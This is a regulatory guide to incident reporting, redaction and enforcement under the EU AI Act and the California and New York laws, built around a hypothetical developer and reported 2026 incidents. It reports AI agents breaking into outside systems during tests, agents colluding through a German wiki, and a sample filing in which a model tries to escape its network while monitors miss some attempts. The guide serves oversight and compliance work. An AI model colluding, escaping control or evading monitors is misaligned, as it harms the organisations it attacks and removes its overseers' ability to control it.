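| Recommended action by authorities | Warn other hospitals that use the same records software |

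The final report adds a root-cause analysis, which describes the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The report also includes patterns from the company's monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

If the developer does not know something yet, it says so in the report, so a short report with two unknowns on 11 October is better than a complete one in November. The entry on the company's response needs the most care. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

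### Signs of risk without a serious incident

The Code has no reporting deadline for warning signs that have not led to a serious incident. These signs may still require a company to update its Model Report or assess its Framework.

| Sign | Incident report | Model Report | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | None, though the data may belong in a report on a related incident | Update if it materially undermines the case for the model's safety | Assess if it suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable |
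| New dangerous capability | None | Update on the same condition | Assess if the capability materially changes the risk |
| Failed safeguard | Only if the failure led to a serious incident, including a serious breach | Update on the same condition | Assess if the safeguards have become materially less effective |
| Crossed risk tier | None | Update on the same condition | Update the forecast of when the company will reach the next tier |

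If a sign meets none of these conditions, the company only has to continue its normal monitoring. The developer in the main example told the AI Office in its Model Report that testers got past its filters in 9 of 300 attempts. If one user gets past them in the same way and achieves nothing, the case for the model's safety hardly changes. If someone publishes a reliable way past the filters, the developer has to update the report, because it listed that event as a reason to reconsider. The developer also listed an attack by a vetted customer, so the hospital case requires both an incident report and an updated Model Report.

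The AI Office may hear about these signs late or not at all, because a Model Report update has no fixed deadline and a Framework assessment stays inside the company unless it leads to a change in the Framework.

Under the Code, a company must also consider serious incidents and near misses involving another developer's model if it is a "similar model". This is a model that the company assumes, based on the information it has, to have materially similar abilities, tendencies and tools. If one developer's agents escape from a test, its competitors may therefore have to reconsider their own safety cases.

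The Code deals awkwardly with strange behaviour that does no obvious damage, as a 2026 case shows. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, which left no obvious deadline for reporting the incident.

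The closest match in the Code is probably "colluding" with other AI models, which it lists among the tendencies that can create systemic risk. If OpenAI had not accounted for this tendency in a Model Report, it would have grounds to update that report. OpenAI would need to file an incident report within five days only if the agents had also committed a serious breach. The researchers reported that some agents had tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

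It is unclear whether OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki. CNA, carrying a Reuters story, reported on 7 September that OpenAI had filed one, though Regnier would not say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both accounts seem to rest on the same remarks by Regnier. In Infobae's version, he confirmed that the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI, but that sentence did not name the incident, so he could have meant an earlier one.

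If the event was reportable, the date OpenAI learned of it would matter. OpenAI officials learned of it weeks before the company acknowledged it on 5 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). OpenAI said at the time that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, its term for unintended behaviour by AI.

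### OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an internal OpenAI test of hacking abilities. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July (OpenAI technical report, August 2026). Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

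If this was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, OpenAI's initial report was due by 25 July, five days after it traced the attack. If OpenAI already had good reason to suspect its agents on 16 July, when Hugging Face published its disclosure, the report was due by 21 July. After an initial report on 25 July, the first intermediate report would have been due by 22 August, unless OpenAI had resolved the incident by then.

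The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". For OpenAI, this presumably means by 21 July, the day it revealed its role. The Commission therefore seems to have heard within a day or so of OpenAI tracing the attack, and within either deadline. But this early briefing may not have included all seven items of an initial report. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the intrusion, but didn't say when.

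### Anthropic's breaches during tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs, apparently prompted by OpenAI's incident. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the tests dated back to April.

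The Code's reporting period would have started when the review gave Anthropic reason to suspect that its models had caused a serious breach, not in April, when the company did not yet know what had happened. Press reports do not give that date. If it was 25 July or later, Anthropic met the deadline by telling the Commission on 30 July. If the review found the first breach on 22 July, Anthropic had to report it by 27 July, even if it wanted to finish checking the other runs first.

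On the officials' account, Anthropic told the Commission by 30 July at the latest, but they did not give an exact day.

### Voluntary or required?

In their quoted remarks, officials did not say whether the companies' briefings were voluntary or required. Financial Express wrote that both companies "voluntarily briefed regulators", but this was its paraphrase of an official who had not used the word. Hardwareluxx, summarising Euronews, also referred to information given voluntarily, which the Commission found insufficient.

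The duty to report already applied in July 2026, so the timing of the briefings does not make them voluntary. However, the Commission could not yet enforce the duty. Because the AI Office was lenient towards signatories in the first year, a late report would probably have had few consequences.

Lawyers disagree on whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters), published by the think tank cep, argues that the incident likely falls outside the rules because the Act exempts testing before release. The European Digital SME Alliance, a trade association, notes that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, which strengthens the case that OpenAI had to report.

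Even if a company accepted that the Act covers its tests, it could deny that such an intrusion met the definition of a serious incident by arguing that it did not cause "serious harm to property". Hardwareluxx reported that the intrusion did not affect other customer-facing models, datasets or packages on Hugging Face. A signatory to the Code would find it harder to deny that the intrusion was reportable, because the Code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable without mentioning further harm.

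### How reporting fails

A company could miss the reporting deadline while arguing about causation. In the hospital case, the customer might claim to have used another developer's model for the decisive steps, and the first developer's lawyers might want forensic proof before telling anyone. That could take weeks, but the report is due five days after the developer has reason to suspect its model. Samwald and colleagues made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The developer should record when an employee first raised a credible suspicion and count the five days from that date.

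Companies and outsiders may also disagree about what happened. On 11 September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal report.

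Euractiv took this as a sign that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. If the agents tried and failed, that reading would be reasonable, because a failed attack is at most a near miss. But the Code also requires a report when a company reasonably suspects that its model led to a serious breach, even if the company cannot confirm the attack. OpenAI has since announced an internal framework meant to speed up its incident reporting.

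According to the Code's recitals, information relevant to an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident. Signatories must keep the information they gather about incidents for at least five years, but the commitment on incident reporting sets no minimum period for ordinary logs that nobody has yet connected to an incident.

In the hospital example, the police arrive 16 days after the attack. A developer that deletes session logs after two weeks would have nothing to compare with the police evidence and could not explain what its model did. Anthropic's review in July 2026 had to go back to April, so logs kept for only 30 days would have been little use. A sensible developer would keep logs of agents' actions for at least several months and stop all automatic deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

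A company may also fail to notice an incident. Outsiders revealed the activity on both the German wiki and RubyGems, and Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. To reduce this problem, the Code requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Once a credible outside report names a company's model, the company cannot easily claim it was unaware.

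The reporting rules also leave a gap for evaluation partners. Article 55 requires the provider to report, but it does not require an outside evaluator, or a company whose platform hosts a test, to tell the provider or the AI Office what it sees. Signatories to the Code must tell users and other third parties about any direct reporting channels, but those third parties do not have to use them. The Commission has launched a tool that lets technology workers report possible violations confidentially, according to Financial Express, but using it is also optional.

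Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the Hugging Face case shows the need for better rules on sharing information. Until such rules exist, a developer can put a duty to report in its contracts with evaluators:

> The evaluator will tell the developer within 24 hours if it suspects that the model has reached any system outside the test. It will keep all logs of the test for at least 12 months. Nothing in this agreement prevents the evaluator from reporting what it saw to the AI Office.

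The developer's deadline depends on what the developer knows, so without the first sentence, an evaluator's silence could delay the start of that deadline for weeks. The third sentence covers cases where the developer learns of an incident but does not report it. Without that sentence, an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement might believe that it had to stay silent too.

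## Separating what the AI Office, the public and US states receive

A large developer may have to describe the same evaluation to the AI Office, the public, and officials in California and New York. The AI Office's version has to be the fullest, so it makes sense to write that one first and prepare the others from it.

### What a provider may leave out

The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, has a different redaction rule for each document.

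| Document | What a signatory may remove |
|---|---|
| Framework for the AI Office | Nothing |
| Model Report for the AI Office | Only what national security laws require it to withhold |
| Serious-incident report | Only what other EU law requires it to withhold, such as some personal data |
| Public summaries | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

A company therefore cannot black out a passage for the AI Office because it contains the company's own trade secrets.

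The exception covers national security laws "to which Signatories are subject", which could include American ones. A US developer that tested its model on classified nuclear questions might have to withhold the results. The exception would apply only if a law required this, not if the government informally asked for it. The Code also accepts "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which use unclassified questions that require similar knowledge. A developer that tests this way should be able to report its results in full.

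The Code does not require companies to explain these redactions. A sensible developer would still mark each one and cite its legal basis, so that officials do not mistake it for a missing test.

### What officials must keep confidential

Article 78 of the Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. Articles 53 and 55 extend this duty to what model providers submit, and the Code confirms that the duty covers documents sent under the Code.

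Officials must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, they must also protect public and national security interests, legal proceedings and classified information. A description of how a company stores its model weights would normally count as confidential business information, although Article 78 has no separate category for a developer's security arrangements.

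The authorities may request only information that is strictly necessary. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it.

The duty still allows some sharing. The Commission can exchange information with national authorities and warn of dangers. Where necessary, it can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality arrangement that gives adequate protection. Trade secret protection also has exceptions, including for whistleblowers who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

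An Oxford Law Blogs post (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because they can claim trade-secret protection with little evidence, while regulators must meet a high standard before disclosing anything. This criticism is partly misplaced, since the "strictly necessary" test limits what officials may request, not what they may disclose. It also has less force for signatories' reports to the AI Office, which they may not redact to protect trade secrets. It has more force for public access, since the public may never learn whether a claim of secrecy was justified.

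Companies now submit documents securely through EU SEND, which the Commission also uses to receive confidential documents in competition cases. They can instead provide a Model Report through a public link, but that would suit only a company willing to publish the whole report.

### Leaks and requests for documents

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because a leaked Model Report could help competitors copy their training methods and show attackers where the safeguards are weak. Maienza explains in *Trade Secrets in the AI Era* that an AI company's advantage often lies in how it trains its systems, and that developers increasingly rely on trade secrets to protect those methods.

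The official safeguard is the duty of confidentiality, which still binds EU staff after they leave their jobs. This gives companies some assurance against deliberate disclosure, but less against a hack of the Commission.

A company's documents could also lawfully become public. Under Regulation 1049/2001, EU citizens and residents can request documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Article 78 does not expressly exempt Model Reports from such requests.

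Marking every page "confidential" may not be enough to prevent disclosure. In 2020, the Court of Justice let the EU's medicines agency release a clinical study report over the objections of its owner, PTC Therapeutics, because the company had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm it. A developer can prepare for a similar dispute by sending the AI Office a list of sensitive passages with a reason for each. An objection that page 41 explains how to get past the developer's filters, for example, is much stronger than a general claim to commercial secrecy.

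### The public summary

Under Measure 10.2, signatories must publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports, and of any updates to them, "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards.

A company does not have to summarise the report on a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. It can skip the Framework summary only if all its models qualify.

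The Code sets no deadline for publication and leaves the company to judge whether a summary is necessary. If businesses are building products on the model, they need to know which safeguards they can rely on, so the company would have a weak case for publishing nothing on the grounds that the AI Office already has the full report. Outside researchers may also spot a flaw in a test that the company and the AI Office both missed.

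### California and New York

For the largest developers, US state law leaves less room for that argument, because it requires them to publish.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version, signed on 27 March 2026, has the same thresholds as SB 53, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that much of the RAISE Act's text was replaced with California's. The amended wording is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

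Both states reserve their fuller duties for "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

| | EU | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; Framework and Model Report for signatories only | Training compute above 10^26 operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
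| Timing | Notification within two weeks; Framework within five business days of confirmation; Model Report by release, or up to 15 business days later | Transparency report by deployment; framework changes within 30 days | The same, plus registration by 1 January 2027 for large developers |
| Content | Compute estimate; full risk policy; detailed results, samples and safeguards | Basic facts about the model; large developers add a framework and summaries of risk assessments | The same, plus ownership and contact details from large developers |
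| Recipient | AI Office; summaries for the public where necessary | Public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | Public; the state's AI office, DIGIT, for registration, incidents and internal use |
| Internal use | Disputed under the Act; signatories must find the risk acceptable | Large developers summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set | The same, but DIGIT must agree to another schedule |
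| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief; 24 hours for the same imminent risks |

The 24-hour warnings go to an appropriate authority, such as the police. In New York, they do not replace the 72-hour report to the state (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026).

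New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers will need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state, and can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day without one. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, and that a similar Illinois law, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires independent audits.

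The developer in the main example has no obligations to either state for its model, which used 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of the states' threshold. A company near 10^26 FLOP should calculate its compute separately for the states. Their laws expressly count the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but do not mention the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU total can include.

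The state laws provide more information about internal use than the EU rules do. If the developer trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and only its San Francisco staff used it, the AI Office would probably receive no Model Report. California would still receive a summary of any assessment the developer had made of catastrophic risk from that use. Both states define catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind.

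### Where one document can serve two regulators

One published framework can meet both states' requirements if the developer writes it to New York's standard. California requires a description of how the company "approaches" each topic, while New York requires a detailed description of how it "handles" each one. The same document could also serve as the public summary of the Framework under the Code.

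A framework written for US states would not automatically satisfy the AI Office. The Code requires risk tiers for large-scale manipulation, which the states' definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. It also requires forecasts of when a model will reach the next tier, which the states do not require. A developer could add both to its state framework, but it would still have to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

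When a company redacts a document that either state law requires it to publish, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Permitted reasons include trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The Code does not require such explanations in public summaries, so a company that wants one public document for both the EU and the states should follow the states' rule.

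Precise public promises also carry more legal risk in the United States. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This gives companies a reason to publish vague thresholds, although the Code calls for measurable ones. Companies may not redact text to avoid a penalty, but they could write a separate, less specific framework for the states.

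A system card can serve as the transparency report in both states and as the public summary of the Model Report if it contains everything each requires. It must be ready on release day, so if a signatory delays its full Model Report by 15 business days, the public could read a summary of the test results before the AI Office receives the full results. The states also require a report for every new or substantially modified model, with no exception for similarly safe models.

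A developer can send the same quarterly summary of internal use to California and New York. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's guidance sets a deadline of 30 days after the end of each quarter. The developer can choose the same schedule in California.

Incident reports are harder to combine because the definitions differ. In the hospital example, a customer used the developer's model to lock patient records. The Code requires a report within five days. Neither state would have required one, even if the model had been above 10^26 FLOP, because a person directed the attack and the harm was far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The Code also requires developers to report theft of model weights, while the two states require this only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe.

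Both states require a report, even if nobody is harmed, when a model in ordinary use deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under the Code, the same event might lead only to an updated Model Report.

If an event must be reported to every authority, the developer can write one account and submit it to each of them by the earliest deadline. The states also ask why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, so the developer should add both to the EU report. Both states can choose to accept compliance with equivalent federal reporting rules, but neither has such a provision for reports to the AI Office.

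### One evaluation, three versions

Suppose the developer trains a successor with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, has annual revenue of $2 billion and operates in both states. It runs its usual cyber test on 20 simulated company networks. The Model Report might include this passage:

> Without refusal training, the model broke into 5 of 20 test networks, succeeding in 31 of 200 attempts. It entered one by combining a flaw in the backup software with a reused administrator password. Outside testers got past the public version's filters in 12 of 400 attempts, each time by splitting the attack across several conversations, but never completed an attack. Tier 2 safeguards apply once the model can break into 2 networks, and Tier 3 safeguards once it can break into 6. We attach five random transcripts and a transcript of one successful attack on each of the five networks.

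The public summary keeps the results but removes the instructions an attacker could use:

> In tests on 20 simulated company networks, a version of the model without refusal training broke into 5. We apply our Tier 3 safeguards to models that break into 6 or more. Only vetted customers may use the model for security work. Outside testers got past the public version's filters in 12 of 400 attempts but never completed an attack. We have left out how the model broke in and how the testers got past the filters because attackers could use this information.

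The passage still includes the filters' failure rate because customers need it and attackers gain little from it. This passage could go into the transparency report for both states, along with the other required facts about the model.

The confidential state filing answers a different question, about what the model could do inside the company:

> From January to March 2028, 140 engineers used the model, including a version without refusal training, to write code. We assessed whether it could cause a catastrophe by evading our control or by carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. It broke into 5 of 20 test networks. In 60 further tests, we instructed it to escape from a copy of our internal network. It never succeeded, but our monitors missed 3 attempts. We judge the risk to be low while the model has no internet access, and will reassess before giving it access.

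The developer leaves out the public version's filters because they do not protect the developer from the version its engineers use. Under New York's guidance, the filing is due by 30 April 2028.

California exempts these filings from public records requests. New York seems to have intended the same, but its exemption refers to summaries submitted under section 1421, while the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A developer should mark any trade secrets in the New York filing, in case someone uses the mismatch to argue for disclosure.

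New York may also pass the filing to other government bodies, and the law does not limit this to American ones. Officials will probably compare what the developer has told each audience. If the public summary described the model as "comfortably below" the point where Tier 3 safeguards apply, the Model Report would show that the model was one network away. California and New York could also penalise the developer for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

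## Answering the AI Office and facing enforcement

The AI Office usually starts checking a disclosure by talking to the company. It has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since August 2025, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice". If talking is not enough, the Act lets the Commission demand information, test the model, require changes and impose fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for testing and fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

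### The powers and their conditions

| Article | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | Too little information from Article 91, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | Require compliance measures or safeguards; have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A measure that is necessary and appropriate; for safeguards, serious concerns from an Article 92 evaluation |
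| 101 | Fine the provider | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the provider to respond |

Before using any of the first three powers, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which is more formal than the technical talks. Under the procedural regulation, an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine. In a dialogue about corrective measures, the provider can offer its own safeguards, and the Commission can make them binding instead of taking further action. If the provider then breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen the case.

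A request for access to a model must give its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and mention the fines for refusing, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The access can cover the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The provider may not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation.

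The developer in the main example reported that a version of its model without refusal training broke into 3 of 20 test networks. Officials who doubted this could ask for the same version and try it on networks the developer had never seen. They could also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record their tests, so that the developer couldn't learn the tasks and train its next model to pass them.

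The Commission can appoint outside experts for this work, including members of the scientific panel. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. That could rule out many of the most experienced evaluators, since developers are often their main source of work. METR, for example, tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. But the Commission did not make such contracts an automatic bar, so it could still appoint an evaluator like METR if satisfied that the evaluator was independent.

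Under Article 93, the Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so a company's alarming Model Report is not enough on its own. The Act does not set this condition for restricting or recalling a model, but those measures must still be necessary and appropriate.

In urgent cases, the procedural regulation also allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin. For example, if there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the provider has probably broken the law. A provider might challenge such an order in court, arguing that the Act asked the Commission for procedural arrangements and safeguards, and that a sales ban goes beyond these. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

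### Fines

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. A developer with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30 per cent of its turnover. The 7 per cent ceiling sometimes mentioned in press reports is for prohibited uses of AI.

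Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The response may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The provider can see the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the unredacted file. When setting the fine, the Commission considers how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

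### A "simple" request is not an optional one

According to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, the first requests, in August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". That title could mislead, because for AI systems the law distinguishes between a simple request and one the Commission makes by formal decision. Mondaq explains that distinction but treats requests about models separately.

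| | AI system, simple request | AI system, request by decision | Model, Article 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine for an incorrect or misleading answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine for an incomplete answer? | No | Yes | Yes |

Article 91 requires a provider to supply the information requested about its model, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. Article 91 does not divide these requests into two types, but in practice the Commission may proceed in two steps. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it can follow an unanswered request with a second one, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine. A provider would be unwise to rely on getting a second request.

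### The requests of August 2026

Mätzler writes that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Euractiv and MLex had both reported the requests by 26 August, so Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right. Euractiv's source was Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, who confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

One set of requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The other set concerned copyright and went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

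A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, TVN24 reported in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Euractiv and Mondaq both wrote that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests alone, but they may have mistaken the total for the copyright figure.

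The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests. Krone's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit* also names Google but gives no source. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers did not get a request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission, so the lack of a request does not show that the AI Office ignored a company.

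Each request must set a deadline, but neither the Commission nor the companies have published those deadlines. The companies had answered by 9 November, 11 weeks after the requests went out, and the AI Office was still analysing their answers.

### Did the requests concern the summer's incidents?

In October, Euronews and Punto Informatico described the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an investigation into those incidents. Virkkunen's statements suggest the August requests were more general and that the questions about particular incidents came later.

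On 9 October, she told the scientific panel that the requests covered three topics. The first was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she again named security, external evaluation and monitoring in Dublin on 14 October, but did not name any company. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have answered the security questions properly without discussing their agents' escapes, so the October reports had some basis.

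On Friday 6 November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She confirmed that the companies had reported incidents, but said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing.

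Virkkunen said investigations could still follow. The word "investigating" is therefore accurate in the everyday sense, but the Commission had not announced formal proceedings that could lead to a fine.

### Preparing an answer

Suppose the AI Office follows up on the hospital attack. On Monday 15 November 2027, it asks the developer in the main example for every case since release in which a vetted customer used the model to attack an outside system. The answer is due on 6 December.

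The developer should first settle what the question covers, such as whether "attack" includes failed attempts. It should ask the AI Office within the first few days and repeat the agreed meaning in its answer, so that nobody can later accuse it of choosing the narrower one. It should keep working while it waits, because asking does not pause the deadline.

One person should be responsible for the whole answer. The security team holds the session logs, the sales team knows who has access, and the lawyers have the incident file. If each team drafts its own paragraph, the totals may not match. The person in charge needs the authority to get records from all three and to delay signing an answer that is wrong.

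The procedural regulation also creates some practical problems for developers. The submission needs a qualified electronic signature, a type with strict identity checks under EU law, and an American executive may not have one. The Commission treats a document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement, so an answer uploaded on the last evening could count as late. It treats a file that contains malware as not received. A developer that attaches working attack code from its model should therefore agree on a safe format with the Commission first.

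Next, the developer should compare the draft with everything it has already filed. The AI Office has the developer's notification, Framework, Model Report and incident reports, and may have seen its public statements and state filings. The developer wrote in the Model Report that only vetted customers could use the model for security work. If the logs show that eight business partners had access without being vetted, the developer should disclose that and correct the Model Report. An answer that left out the partners because the AI Office asked only about vetted customers might be literally accurate, but officials would probably find it misleading.

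The developer should also mark each confidential passage, explain why it is confidential and prepare a version without it. Once proceedings are open, the European Commission can set a deadline for this, and may treat unmarked information as not confidential if the developer misses it. Marking passages from the start avoids a search through hundreds of pages later.

Finally, the answer should separate what the developer knows from what it has not yet checked:

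> As your office confirmed on 18 November, "attack" includes failed attempts. We know of one case, which we reported on 11 October. We had 212 vetted customers between 6 September and 15 November. We have reviewed the sessions of 140 and will finish the other 72 by 20 December, so there may be cases we have not found. We suspended the customer in the known case on 6 October, 16 days after the attack, when police showed us their evidence.

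The developer should not rely on this wording alone to excuse an unfinished review. If it cannot finish by 6 December, it should ask for an extension before then and explain why it needs one. The Commission may grant it if the reasons are good and the delay would not harm its investigation.

### When the answer is itself a breach

Suppose the developer had instead replied, "There has been one case, and we suspended the customer immediately." On 14 December, its review finds a second customer who tried to attack a bank. The reply would have been wrong about the number of cases and misleading about the suspension, which came 16 days after the first customer's attack.

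Under Article 101, an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer is a breach separate from whatever the Commission was asking about, with the same maximum fine. The Commission could fine a developer for its answer even if its vetting and monitoring were entirely adequate. It would not need to prove that the developer lied, because negligence is enough, and writing "one case" when a third of the customers have not been reviewed looks negligent. The developer remains responsible for the answer even if outside lawyers submit it.

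An incomplete answer can be harder to recognise. If the AI Office asks for all evaluations of cyber offence and the developer sends only those in its Model Report, the answer leaves out the tests it ran but did not report, even if every sentence is true. The developer should either include those tests or say that they exist and ask whether officials want them.

A developer that finds an error after filing should correct it at once. Correcting it does not undo the breach, but the size of a fine depends partly on how long the breach lasted, and the developer is in a much better position if it reports the mistake to officials itself.

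### Which records to keep, and for how long

| Record | Minimum period | Who must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards | 10 years after release | Signatories, under the Code |
| Technical documentation | 10 years after release | A non-EU provider's authorised representative, under Article 54 of the Act |
| Information about serious incidents | 5 years | Signatories, under the Code |
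| Answers to the AI Office and the data behind them | None set | No one, but any provider would be wise to |

Keeping incident records for five years may not be enough. The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or of the day continuing conduct ended. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of 10 years. Suppose the developer had filed its report on the hospital attack two weeks late, on 25 October 2027. If nothing restarted the period, the Commission could fine it until October 2032. The request of 15 November would move that deadline to November 2032, and later steps could move it to as late as October 2037. A developer that destroyed its records after five years might be unable to show when it first suspected its model. Once the AI Office has asked about an incident, the developer should keep the file for 10 years.

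The developer should also keep the query that produced each number it submits. A figure such as "212 vetted customers" is hard to defend three years later if nobody knows which database it came from or whether it included suspended accounts.

### Can the AI Office test what it is told?

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament. The safety unit has roughly four people for each of the 10 or so companies that received the safety questions. They must read the Frameworks and Model Reports, follow up on incidents and prepare evaluations, and a single company may release several models a year.

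Pour Demain, a think tank, found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The two figures are not exactly comparable, because people outside the safety unit also supervise models, but the unit would have to quadruple to reach 160 on its own.

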